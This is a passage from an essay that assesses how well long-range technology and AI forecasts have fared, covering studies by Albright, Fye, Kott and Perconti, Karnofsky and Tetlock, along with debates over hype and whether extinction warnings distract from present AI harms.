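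This is strong evidence against the book, because much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. Kelly also cites four later studies of groups whose prophecies failed, two of them on the Jehovah's Witnesses. In all four, the failure weakened the group or at least did not lead it to seek converts. Reviews have found that such groups usually survive, but they may have missed many that didn't, because a group that has broken up is harder to find and study.

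In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas accepts that the study had ethical problems but doubts that its flaws do much harm to the theory of cognitive dissonance. He adds that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their belief in UFOs. Martin's recantation was also qualified. She suggested that the promised lifting up might have been spiritual, and later conceded that nobody can predict such things to the day.

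Kelly and Gulyas are partly discussing different claims. Belief in the flood, which had a date, collapsed, while the undated belief that aliens are in touch with humanity survived, as undated claims usually can. AI forecasters may likewise keep their general expectation after a predicted year passes, but the saucer group is poor evidence that they will become more fervent. Tetlock's figures are a better guide because they come from many experts, and they mostly show people changing their minds too little.

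### Missing records

Faulty memories would matter less if somebody kept the old forecasts and checked them. Muehlhauser found that many long-range forecasting exercises had no definite plan for doing this. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent ones, including their funders, ever went back to check the results. This is unsurprising given the incentives. A study of the year 2000 published in 1967 could win its authors attention immediately, but many of them would have retired by the time anyone could check it.

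Commercial forecasters have a further reason to avoid checking their predictions. Whatley and Agar point out that a futurist who can't seem better than others at seeing ahead has no competitive advantage. They looked at the Future Today Institute, a consultancy that has since changed its name. Its 2022 report said that synthetic biology "will make aging a treatable pathology" but gave no date. Asked about earlier publications, a spokesperson said the firm no longer kept its past reports. The reason may be innocent, but it leaves customers unable to work out whether the firm's advice has been any good.

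Without the full list of predictions, the successful ones are easy to advertise but provide almost no evidence of forecasting skill. A firm that makes fifty bold predictions, each with a one-in-five chance of coming true, can expect ten successes. A brochure listing only those ten would be accurate and look impressive, and readers seldom have time to look for the other forty. According to LeCompte, they judge forecasters by fame, employer and the amount of detail in the story, which may even be associated with lower accuracy.

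Researchers lose records as well. Maes did not keep her data on uploading, so nobody can check the claim that became the Maes–Garreau law. Even a published correction can fail to reach people. Some still cite Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken comparison of experts and non-experts, which has since been corrected.

### Failures that people remember too well

Gaps in the record protect bad forecasters, but they also make new forecasts easier to dismiss. Muehlhauser observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of anecdotes. People who think it possible list old forecasts that look prescient, and people who think it hopeless list ones that failed badly. In AI, the failures are much better known, so a skeptic can respond to a new forecast by quoting Simon.

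In a 2016 study of past AI predictions, Muehlhauser found that there was real hype, which peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how much of it the most famous predictions contained. Simon's line is milder in context. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him. After about 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI as something to expect soon. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercially useful programs for narrow tasks.

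The 1972 survey of computer scientists is probably the best single piece of evidence, because more respondents expected to wait over fifty years for AI than under twenty. The cautious group was right on almost any definition, but hardly anyone quotes them, because a cautious answer in a questionnaire does not make a good anecdote. Hindsight bias may also play a part, since the optimists' mistake looks more obvious now that we know how long AI took.

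The optimism was real, however. All six predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' edited collection were due before 2010, and all failed. People who volunteered a date in public were far too hopeful, while experts who answered a survey were divided. The old failures are therefore a good reason to discount an enthusiast's confident date, but a weaker reason to discount the expectations of a broad group of researchers. The sceptics' record is harder to assess. Those who called human-level AI impossible gave no date, so the collection doesn't include them, and nobody has counted how many of the things they ruled out are now done by machines.

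## How long-range forecasts have scored when someone checked

A few researchers have collected old forecasts, dull ones as well as famous ones, and counted how many came true. For forecasts made more than ten years ahead, the success rates they found range from 14 to 76 per cent. Much of the gap comes from which forecasts the researchers chose and what they accepted as a success, though some forecasters were no doubt better than others.

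### A hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It lists a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific backgrounds rate each prediction. They gave 1 ("Bingo") or 2 ("Okay") to predictions that had come true, 3 ("Not Yet") to those that still might, and 4 or 5 to those that were plainly wrong.

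About 45 of the hundred forecasts were counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was 2 or lower. This standard is stricter than it looks, because a forecast that seven judges rate "Okay" and one rates "Not Yet" averages 2.125 and fails.

The judges gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967, so people could extend the trend.

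Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, accepted these ratings and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation "a great likelihood" of arriving by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. They may have expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or only thought that each of those 90 to 95 had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also has a list of "less likely" innovations with odds as high as 83 per cent, so the odds for the main list should be higher.

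Kahn and Wiener were overconfident whether they gave each innovation a 90 per cent chance or a 65 per cent chance. If 45 per cent of the innovations arrived, their Brier score is 0.45 in the first case and 0.29 in the second, both worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent throughout. In their defence, they also wrote that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future, though that is hard to reconcile with a list of things they called very likely.

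### Fourteen per cent and 76 per cent

The lowest success rate comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). It used a set of 310 forecasts checked for the US Department of Defense, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A forecast succeeded if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones.

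This rule is strict for short forecasts, since a two-year forecast can be off by only about seven months. It allows longer forecasts a larger error, which makes their fall to 14 per cent more striking. But the figure measures timing, and many of the events did happen at some point. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, while methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

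The highest score comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a fully tested system. They could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

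The same forecast can pass under one rule and fail under the other. If somebody predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain drone by 2020, and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the drone came before their window opened in mid-2012. Fye and colleagues also dropped forecasts that looked more than twenty years ahead as outliers, so their 14 per cent figure doesn't measure accuracy at the horizons that Kott and Perconti studied.

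| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations from one book | Up to 33 years | Judges' average rating was "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts from many documents | 11 to 20 years | The event came within 30% of the horizon, early or late | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements from five sources | 20 to 30 years | The technology existed by the deadline, with partial credit | 76% |

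Kott and Perconti probably raised their figure by leaving out vague statements and by using only judges who worked for the army whose future equipment was being forecast. The pool also contains statements that contradict each other. The novelist expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another author expected no such guns on ground or air vehicles. A collection that includes both sides of a dispute will usually contain a correct forecast, but a reader in 1999 would not have known which one to believe. Kott and Perconti may also have lowered the figure by deleting caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", which was unfair to careful authors, and by publishing two years before the deadline.

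They also offer a more generous measure, which counts a statement as correct if it pointed to research that had advanced and was still attracting investment. By that measure, 89 per cent of the statements were correct. Simon's forecast that machines would do any work "that a man can do" would have passed the same test in 1980, even though machines could not do so then.

In this study and Albright's, forecasts about information did better than forecasts about physical things. Kott and Perconti report an average of 0.87 for sensing, computing and command systems, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better, but could not explain why.

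Accuracy may not keep falling after the first ten years. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) analysed 423 forecasts of ten years or more about technology, population, energy and other subjects, and found no difference in accuracy between time horizons. Part of the reason may be that Mullins also used the 30 per cent rule, which lets a thirty-year forecast pass even if it is nine years out in either direction. The sources included Kahn and Wiener's book, so this test is not fully independent of Albright's.

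### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

People often become known as forecasters because they got something right, which makes them a biased sample. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) looked for people who had thought about the future but were famous for something else. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction, and had the consultancy Arb Research score predictions from about a third of their non-fiction. The table covers predictions at least thirty years ahead.

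| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, ignoring ambiguous | Correct, counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. He also expected transparent cubes that showed three-dimensional television. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

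Most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions, so many of those it marked incorrect missed a deadline the author never set. Individual verdicts are also disputable. In 1949, Heinlein predicted space travel in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this incorrect, and one of Karnofsky's readers on LessWrong objected. People reached orbit in 1961, so the verdict depends on what "space travel" means.

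Arb also rated how difficult each prediction had been, from 1 for something generally known to 5 for "prescient, no trend to go off". Asimov was right on 10 of 21 difficult predictions that Arb could settle, Clarke on 14 of 24, and Heinlein on 1 of 17. Oddly, Clarke did better on the difficult predictions than on the rest. Perhaps he knew most about the subjects on which he was boldest, or the scorers found it easier to call a prediction prescient if it had come true.

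Karnofsky concludes that Asimov was impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, and that the overall record is "fine", though he admits that there is no clear benchmark. He has a reason to want a favourable result, since he argues that AI could make this the most important century in history and is answering readers who doubt that anyone can see so far ahead. His best point is that overconfident forecasters can still have something useful to say. Kahn and Wiener claimed far too much certainty, yet nearly half of their list came true. But a 45 per cent success rate across many subjects does not mean that a particular claim about AI has a 45 per cent chance of being right.

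The blogger Dan Luu worked through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached a much harsher verdict. Every one had a poor record, and the accuracy scores he could calculate ranged from 3 to 10 per cent. Luu also marked much more strictly than other people did. He scored one list of Kurzweil's predictions at 7 per cent, while an admirer had claimed 86 per cent for the same list.

Judges can also be too harsh because old predictions sound silly. Gavin Leech of Arb writes that he often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under another name.

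### Why Muehlhauser learned so little

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study to find out how much a grant-maker should rely on long-range forecasts. In 2019 he concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from that study or any earlier one.

Some of his reasons concern forecasts that researchers have to leave out because the wording is too vague or the data are missing. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but Mullins's team found no figures for exactly that year. The team verified only 435 of the 761 forecasts that had seemed clear enough to assess, partly for lack of time. Even so, those 435 may lean towards things that governments measure regularly, such as population, and these tend to change slowly.

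Forecasters also seldom stated their confidence, so nobody can measure their calibration. There is usually no baseline either, meaning a score that someone could get without special skill. Anyone can correctly predict that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent in Luu's review, mostly by taking the cautious side of bets against people with bold views. That takes some judgement, but his score isn't comparable with Asimov's 44 per cent. Muehlhauser suggests setting a baseline by polling educated people when the forecasts are made, or by extending past trends. Fye and colleagues and Mullins compared the forecasts they assessed with random guesses, but Muehlhauser did not find these comparisons convincing.

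Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate. Long-range exercises often had no plan to check the results, and they rarely made people compete on the same questions, so careful forecasters had little chance to outscore careless ones. Some studies that did plan to check used scoring rules that did not reliably reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believed.

Mullins, like Fye and colleagues, found that methods based on trends were more accurate than expert opinion. The methods may be better, but people can only extend a trend where they have data, and subjects with good data may be easier to predict by any method. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to assign methods to questions at random. Muehlhauser adds that results from one kind of question may not apply to another. Most forecasts in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project looked only one to six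 months ahead, so its successes are weak evidence about forecasts for 2050.

Kott and Perconti also worry that a list of old forecasts shows which predicted technologies never arrived, but not which technologies arrived without being on the list. An army that failed to foresee an important weapon could be in as much trouble as one that waited for a weapon nobody could build.

### A 25-year test with probabilities

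Tetlock and colleagues avoided several of these problems by asking forecasters for probabilities on fairly precise questions. They asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away. By 2022 the researchers could score all the answers.

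| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 questions (12%) | 9 of 40 questions (23%) |
| Specialists' Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score for always giving the average rate of change | About 0.08 | About 0.13 |

The Brier scores are averages over the three horizons. The usual benchmark of 0.25 is too easy to beat when events are this rare, so the last row is a better comparison. That comparison is also demanding, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 knew how often changes would happen. Both groups scored better than the last row on both subjects.

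Specialists did clearly better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons. When they gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for non-specialists. On borders, non-specialists did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Accuracy on borders also fell faster as the horizon lengthened, with each extra year adding about 0.005 to the Brier score, against 0.002 for nuclear weapons. A plausible reason is that a bomb programme takes years and needs equipment that specialists know how to look for, whereas a single war can move a border.

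Averaging many forecasters' answers improved accuracy, and helped most with 25-year forecasts. This would make sense if the errors in very long forecasts are mostly random, since random errors tend to cancel out.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 described themselves as nuclear specialists. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of 0.1, so they rounded small risks up or down, and 65 per cent of all their answers were zero. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

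The nuclear results depend on very few events. The five changes in the table are only three distinct ones, because Pakistan and North Korea are each counted in both years and India is counted in one. The test that showed the specialists' advantage compared 126 combinations of question and horizon, but these are not 126 separate pieces of evidence, because a country that tests a bomb within ten years has also done so within twenty-five.

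The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists gave 11 per cent for the next 25 years and 40 per cent for the next 100, and the others gave 18 and 42. If the yearly risk is constant, 11 per cent over 25 years implies 37 per cent over a century, close to the specialists' 40, while 18 per cent implies 55, well above the others' 42. The specialists were therefore more consistent, but nobody can fully score the 100-year forecasts until 2097.

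The study is good evidence that forecasting 25 years ahead is not always hopeless. It is less useful for judging forecasts of human-level AI or uploading. Forecasters could study how countries had acquired nuclear weapons before 1988, but they have no past cases of mind uploading to study.

### Grind and insight

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished goals that need only *grind*, the steady application of work and money, from goals that need *insight*, a new idea that work and money cannot guarantee. This distinction may explain why some technologies are easier to forecast than others. People can estimate grind fairly well because they have seen similar projects before, so a new video game, for example, often comes out late but seldom by decades.

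The distinction fits Albright's results reasonably well. Engineers made computers cheaper through a long series of improvements, so a forecaster in 1967 could extend the trend, but human hibernation needed discoveries that nobody had made. The distinction also shows where extending a trend goes wrong. Computing power grew roughly as Sandberg and Bostrom's faster trend implied, but brain emulation also needed data and ideas. Kurzweil relied on similar trends, but volunteers rated most of his predictions for 2019 false.

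In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used a future proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about the pattern of the prime numbers, as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. They thought the hypothesis's age hinted that a proof was not close. It was proved with AI in November 2026.

This was surprising, but not wildly so. Someone who knew in 2012 only that the problem had gone unsolved for 153 years could have used the earlier calculation with an unknown hazard rate. Under the same starting assumptions, it gives a 14 / (20 + 153 + 14), or about 7.5 per cent, chance of a proof within fourteen years. The event therefore supports Armstrong and Sotala's advice to put wide margins on forecasts of insight more than it supports their hint about this particular problem.

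The proof also blurs the distinction between insight and grind. If AI systems can find new mathematical ideas, and find more with more computing power, then insight can partly come from grind. Forecasters could then use trends in AI to estimate when other hard problems will be solved. One proof cannot show how reliable such estimates would be, and mathematical ideas are easier to test than biological ones, which still require experiments.

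### AI milestones that came early

The best-known early forecasts of machine intelligence gave dates that were too soon, but many recent forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the typical expert and the typical superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 or later, but it did so in July 2025. The institute's 2026 panel was probably also too cautious about software tasks, and the speed-up that METR estimated in November surprised even the AI Futures Project, which expects very fast progress.

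Forecasters do not always guess too late, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts with results on five sets of test problems. The forecasts were about right for advanced mathematics and AI research tasks, and fairly close for repairing software and operating a computer. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, they were 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suggests that some people ignored the existing trend because the test sounded hard, and that some overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores.

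This comparison is informative because it includes every forecast in the set, whether or not progress was fast. Lists of milestones that came early are less reliable because, like any tally taken before the deadlines, they can include predicted dates that proved too late but not yet those that will prove too early.

That bias makes it hard to say how common the mistake is, but some achievements did arrive earlier than forecast. Most forecasters shared an assumption about how fast language models would improve, and when it proved wrong, they all predicted dates that were too late. Their misses therefore don't count as many independent errors. The optimists of the 1960s had also missed together, but their dates were too early. Moving every date earlier would be a crude correction, since the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed moved most of their dates for particular achievements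 later between 2016 and 2023.

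## What untestable predictions do to public discussion

People act on forecasts long before anyone can check them. A prediction about 2050 can influence what a government funds this year, and the money can't be recovered if the prediction proves wrong. Critics say that long-range claims about AI, nanotechnology and human enhancement do several kinds of damage in the meantime. Researchers have tested one of these criticisms with randomised experiments. Others are plausible but have little evidence behind them, and several apply to sceptics as much as to enthusiasts.

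### How the "if" gets lost

Writers can turn a guess into a premise within a single sentence. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) collects examples from writing about the ethics of future technology, in which writers suggest something that might happen in the first half of a sentence and call for attention to it now in the second. In one example, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wrote that if molecular manufacturing were achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for global abundance and organise our economies differently. This skips the question of how likely such manufacturing is, which most people would want answered before they planned a new economy.

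The same thing can happen when a prediction is stated without an "if". In 2006 a Guardian article described a future, 30 years away, in which people would live to 110 and routinely use brain implants. The writer assured readers that this was not far-fetched, because it was the most conservative of the scenarios under debate. The prediction seemed credible because people were discussing it. Nordmann objects that the writer had not based this assurance on consulting brain scientists or medical researchers.

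Nordmann also quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words on a screen by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020, "assuming a similar rate of progress". That date doesn't follow from the figures. If the speed rises by the same amount each year, it reaches about 170 bits, or four words, a minute in 2020. If it multiplies by 20 every four years, it reaches the speed of natural speech, 150 words a minute, by about 2013.

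In 2023 a team at Stanford University reported that a woman with paralysis could communicate at 62 words a minute through brain implants, less than half the speed of conversation. The minutes were therefore wrong about 2020. But Nordmann's claim that no current trend led from the spelling devices to speech-like communication of thought now looks too strong, although he could answer that the implants decode attempts to move the mouth, not thoughts.

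He worries mainly that such predictions waste ethical concern, which he regards as a scarce resource. He thought that talk of mind-reading machines was using it up while few people discussed deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes were already changing patients' movements and moods. He contrasts such talk with the debate on global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real and then asked what to do about it. He doesn't object to immortality as a thought experiment about what people want, as long as nobody presents it as foresight.

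The philosopher Rebecca Roache defended speculative ethics against Nordmann in 2008. She argued that if people discussed only likely scenarios, scientists would get no ethical guidance on where their work might lead, and some of the most important ethical projects would never start. She thought we should direct our attention where it can do the most good, which depends on a scenario's stakes as well as its probability.

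Suppose one problem is certain to do 10 units of harm, while another has a 2 per cent chance of doing 1,000. The expected harm is 10 units from the first and 20 from the second, so by Roache's reasoning the unlikely problem should take priority if preparation helps equally with both. If its probability is only 0.5 per cent, its expected harm falls to 5 units and the certain problem should come first. Roache is right that a low probability doesn't rule a scenario out, but her method needs at least a rough probability, which the sentences Nordmann collected leave out. It also needs an estimate of how much early preparation helps. For example, a plan drawn up in 2007 for an economy of abundance would probably be useless to people who could study real factories.

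AI is the hardest case for Nordmann's argument. His examples of premature concern included the proposal to change criminal law so that courts could hold machines responsible. AI agents now carry out long tasks by themselves, so who should answer for the damage they do is a practical question. He also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for writing in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann took this to mean that whatever we can't rule out is as likely as not. Bostrom's wording was milder, and his advice to consider the possibility looks good today.

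Nordmann's doubts about molecular manufacturing and immortality have held up much better. He suggested that critics concentrate on the visions behind research that already has funding. Critics who followed that rule in 2007 would have focused on nanotechnology, which governments were funding heavily, rather than human-level AI, which received very little government money.

Other philosophers have tried to give speculation a limited role. Armin Grunwald accepts speculation about new technology if people make clear what sort of knowledge it rests on, but denies that it is applied ethics. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* accepts far-fetched examples in basic moral philosophy, where principles may have to hold even in extreme cases, but much less readily in advice about real patients.

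Recent critics of AI speculation are often angrier. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that terms such as AGI and superintelligence are so vague that they leave room for unfounded claims, which is a fair criticism. Grba also complains that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would come into existence, but Bostrom's book has a chapter on possible routes. Grba attributes part of the appeal of these ideas to "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality", which doesn't help determine whether the ideas are true.

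*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues more narrowly that when companies describe their systems with words like "think" and "understand", audiences infer abilities the systems don't have. Whether such words mislead depends on what the systems can do, so critics need to recheck this as AI improves.

### Promises that raise money

An optimistic forecast can help to make itself come true. Sociologists study this effect in a field called the sociology of expectations. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarises the argument in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) that promises attract investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promised technology more likely. Expectations also build "mutually binding obligations and agendas", according to an article quoted by Nerlich (2017).

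Harro van Lente, one of the founders of the field, described how a promise becomes a requirement. A laboratory wins a grant by promising a result. The funder makes that result a target of its programme, and rival laboratories adopt the same target to avoid falling behind. After a few years, nobody involved can easily admit that the target began as a guess.

Moore's law is probably the best-known example. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore pointed out that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly, and chip companies later used the trend as a timetable. Nordmann accepts that the trend held roughly for decades, but says it did so because the industry planned around it. If so, Moore's law is weak evidence that similar trends will hold for technologies that no industry is building to a schedule.

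*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies these ideas to AGI. Ordinary hype is about a product that people can soon try, whereas "deep hype" is about a transformation of civilisation so distant and ill-defined that nobody can check the promise now, which keeps attention and investment coming. The paper's main evidence is statements by industry leaders and the money they raised. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then a record for a private technology company, to pursue AGI.

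That theory would explain why investors pay, but the paper does not measure what they believed. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users by then, so an investor could have bought into OpenAI for the product and ignored the prophecy. The dates that Belsunces Gonçalves quotes also fit the theory poorly, because they are fairly near, even though the predicted events are vague. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2024 of "a few thousand days" to superintelligence, which means 2030 if "a few" is two and 2035 if it is four.

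The vagueness of "AGI" also causes problems when a contract depends on the term, and OpenAI and Microsoft found that they needed a criterion for deciding whether it had been reached. According to reports that Belsunces Gonçalves cites, they agreed that AGI would mean at least $100 billion in profits, which is a strange measure of intelligence. In October 2025 they announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

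In *Futurehype: The Tyranny of Prophecy* (1989), Max Dublin argued that predictions put pressure on people. Those who believe that a future is coming anyway ask how to adapt to it and stop asking whether they want it. The Guardian article that Nordmann criticised had a headline about a race with no stop button, which implies that voters have nothing to decide.

Nobody can refute the claim that a technology is inevitable, because it gives no date by which the technology must arrive. Yet people do sometimes reject a future that experts expected. In 1967, Kahn and Wiener thought it very likely that people would be mining with nuclear explosives by 2000, but their forecast left out the possibility that the public would refuse. The United States had a programme for such uses and ended it in 1977, partly because the public objected.

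Some pressures to develop a technology are real, though. If one country bans it, its rivals may develop it anyway, and somebody has to point this out. A forecaster can do so and still leave room for discussion by stating what would change the outcome, as in "this will happen unless the United States and China agree to prevent it". Yudkowsky and Soares call the development of superintelligence predictable but still campaign for a treaty against it.

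### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing problems. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning behind such complaints:

1. Talk of extinction by AI increases hype and investment, helps technology executives to dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
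2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts people from those harms.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. The evidence on politicians counts against the argument, because California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

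They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction may occur. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.) Parts of their case are weak. One governor's decisions are poor evidence about legislators in general, and a lack of evidence that talk of extinction attracted investors doesn't show that it didn't. They also leave out the premise on which the complaint seems to depend most, that funders, reporters and legislators have limited time and money, so giving more to extinction means giving less to something else. Present harms may get less attention from some groups and not from others, and the best experiments so far concern the general public.

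*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the same newspaper style, so that differences in people's answers would come from the content. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table compares readers of the existential-risk headlines with the control group.

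| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Headlines about extinction made people take extinction more seriously. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the lower three rows should show falls. The only fall is in the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The larger third experiment did not repeat the result. Its published figures imply that a fall of up to about 0.2 points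 could have gone undetected, but probably not one of 0.4. In all groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of such headlines. The rating scales also let people report more worry about everything at once, whereas an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between concerns. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the distraction of institutions as an open question, and cites researchers who think that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords has warned that exaggerated fears for human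 existence must not distract policymakers, though the warning doesn't show whether legislators avoided that distraction.

Campaigners have a different reason to doubt that warnings of extinction are distracting the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Most of them work for advocacy or campaign organisations, so they have practical experience of the problem but also a stake in the findings.

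Worry about AI is widespread. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 per cent of people were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

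These polls do not show what caused the worry. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. During those months, millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, and hundreds of scientists and executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. Either could explain the increase, as could news about jobs or cheating in schools. Hoes and Gilardi could isolate the effect of their headlines only because they randomly assigned people to read them.

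### Rewards for boldness

The forecasts that reach the public are not a fair sample of what experts think. In Tetlock's study of political experts, those whom journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than their less famous colleagues, and more overconfident. Perhaps editors prefer confident people with one big idea because hedged forecasts are dull on television, or perhaps fame makes people confident.

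Correctly predicting a rare event can make someone famous, but it may be a sign of poor judgement. The management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang showed this in 2010 with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economic forecasters. The forecasters who correctly predicted more of the extreme outcomes tended to have a worse record overall.

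Suppose, as an invented example, that a crash happens in 5 years out of 100. A careful forecaster predicts a crash only twice and is right once. A reckless one predicts a crash in 40 of the years and is right four times. The careful forecaster is wrong in 5 years (four missed crashes and one false alarm) and the reckless one in 37. Yet the reckless forecaster is four times as likely to have predicted any particular crash. If the two types are equally common, 80 per cent of those who predicted it are reckless.

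People who predicted rapid AI progress were not necessarily reckless. The effect arises only when people judge forecasters by one success without seeing their full record. Anyone who claims credit for predicting today's language models should therefore also produce their old predictions about self-driving cars, robots and unemployment. Someone who became known for doubting one overrated product should likewise produce their other predictions.

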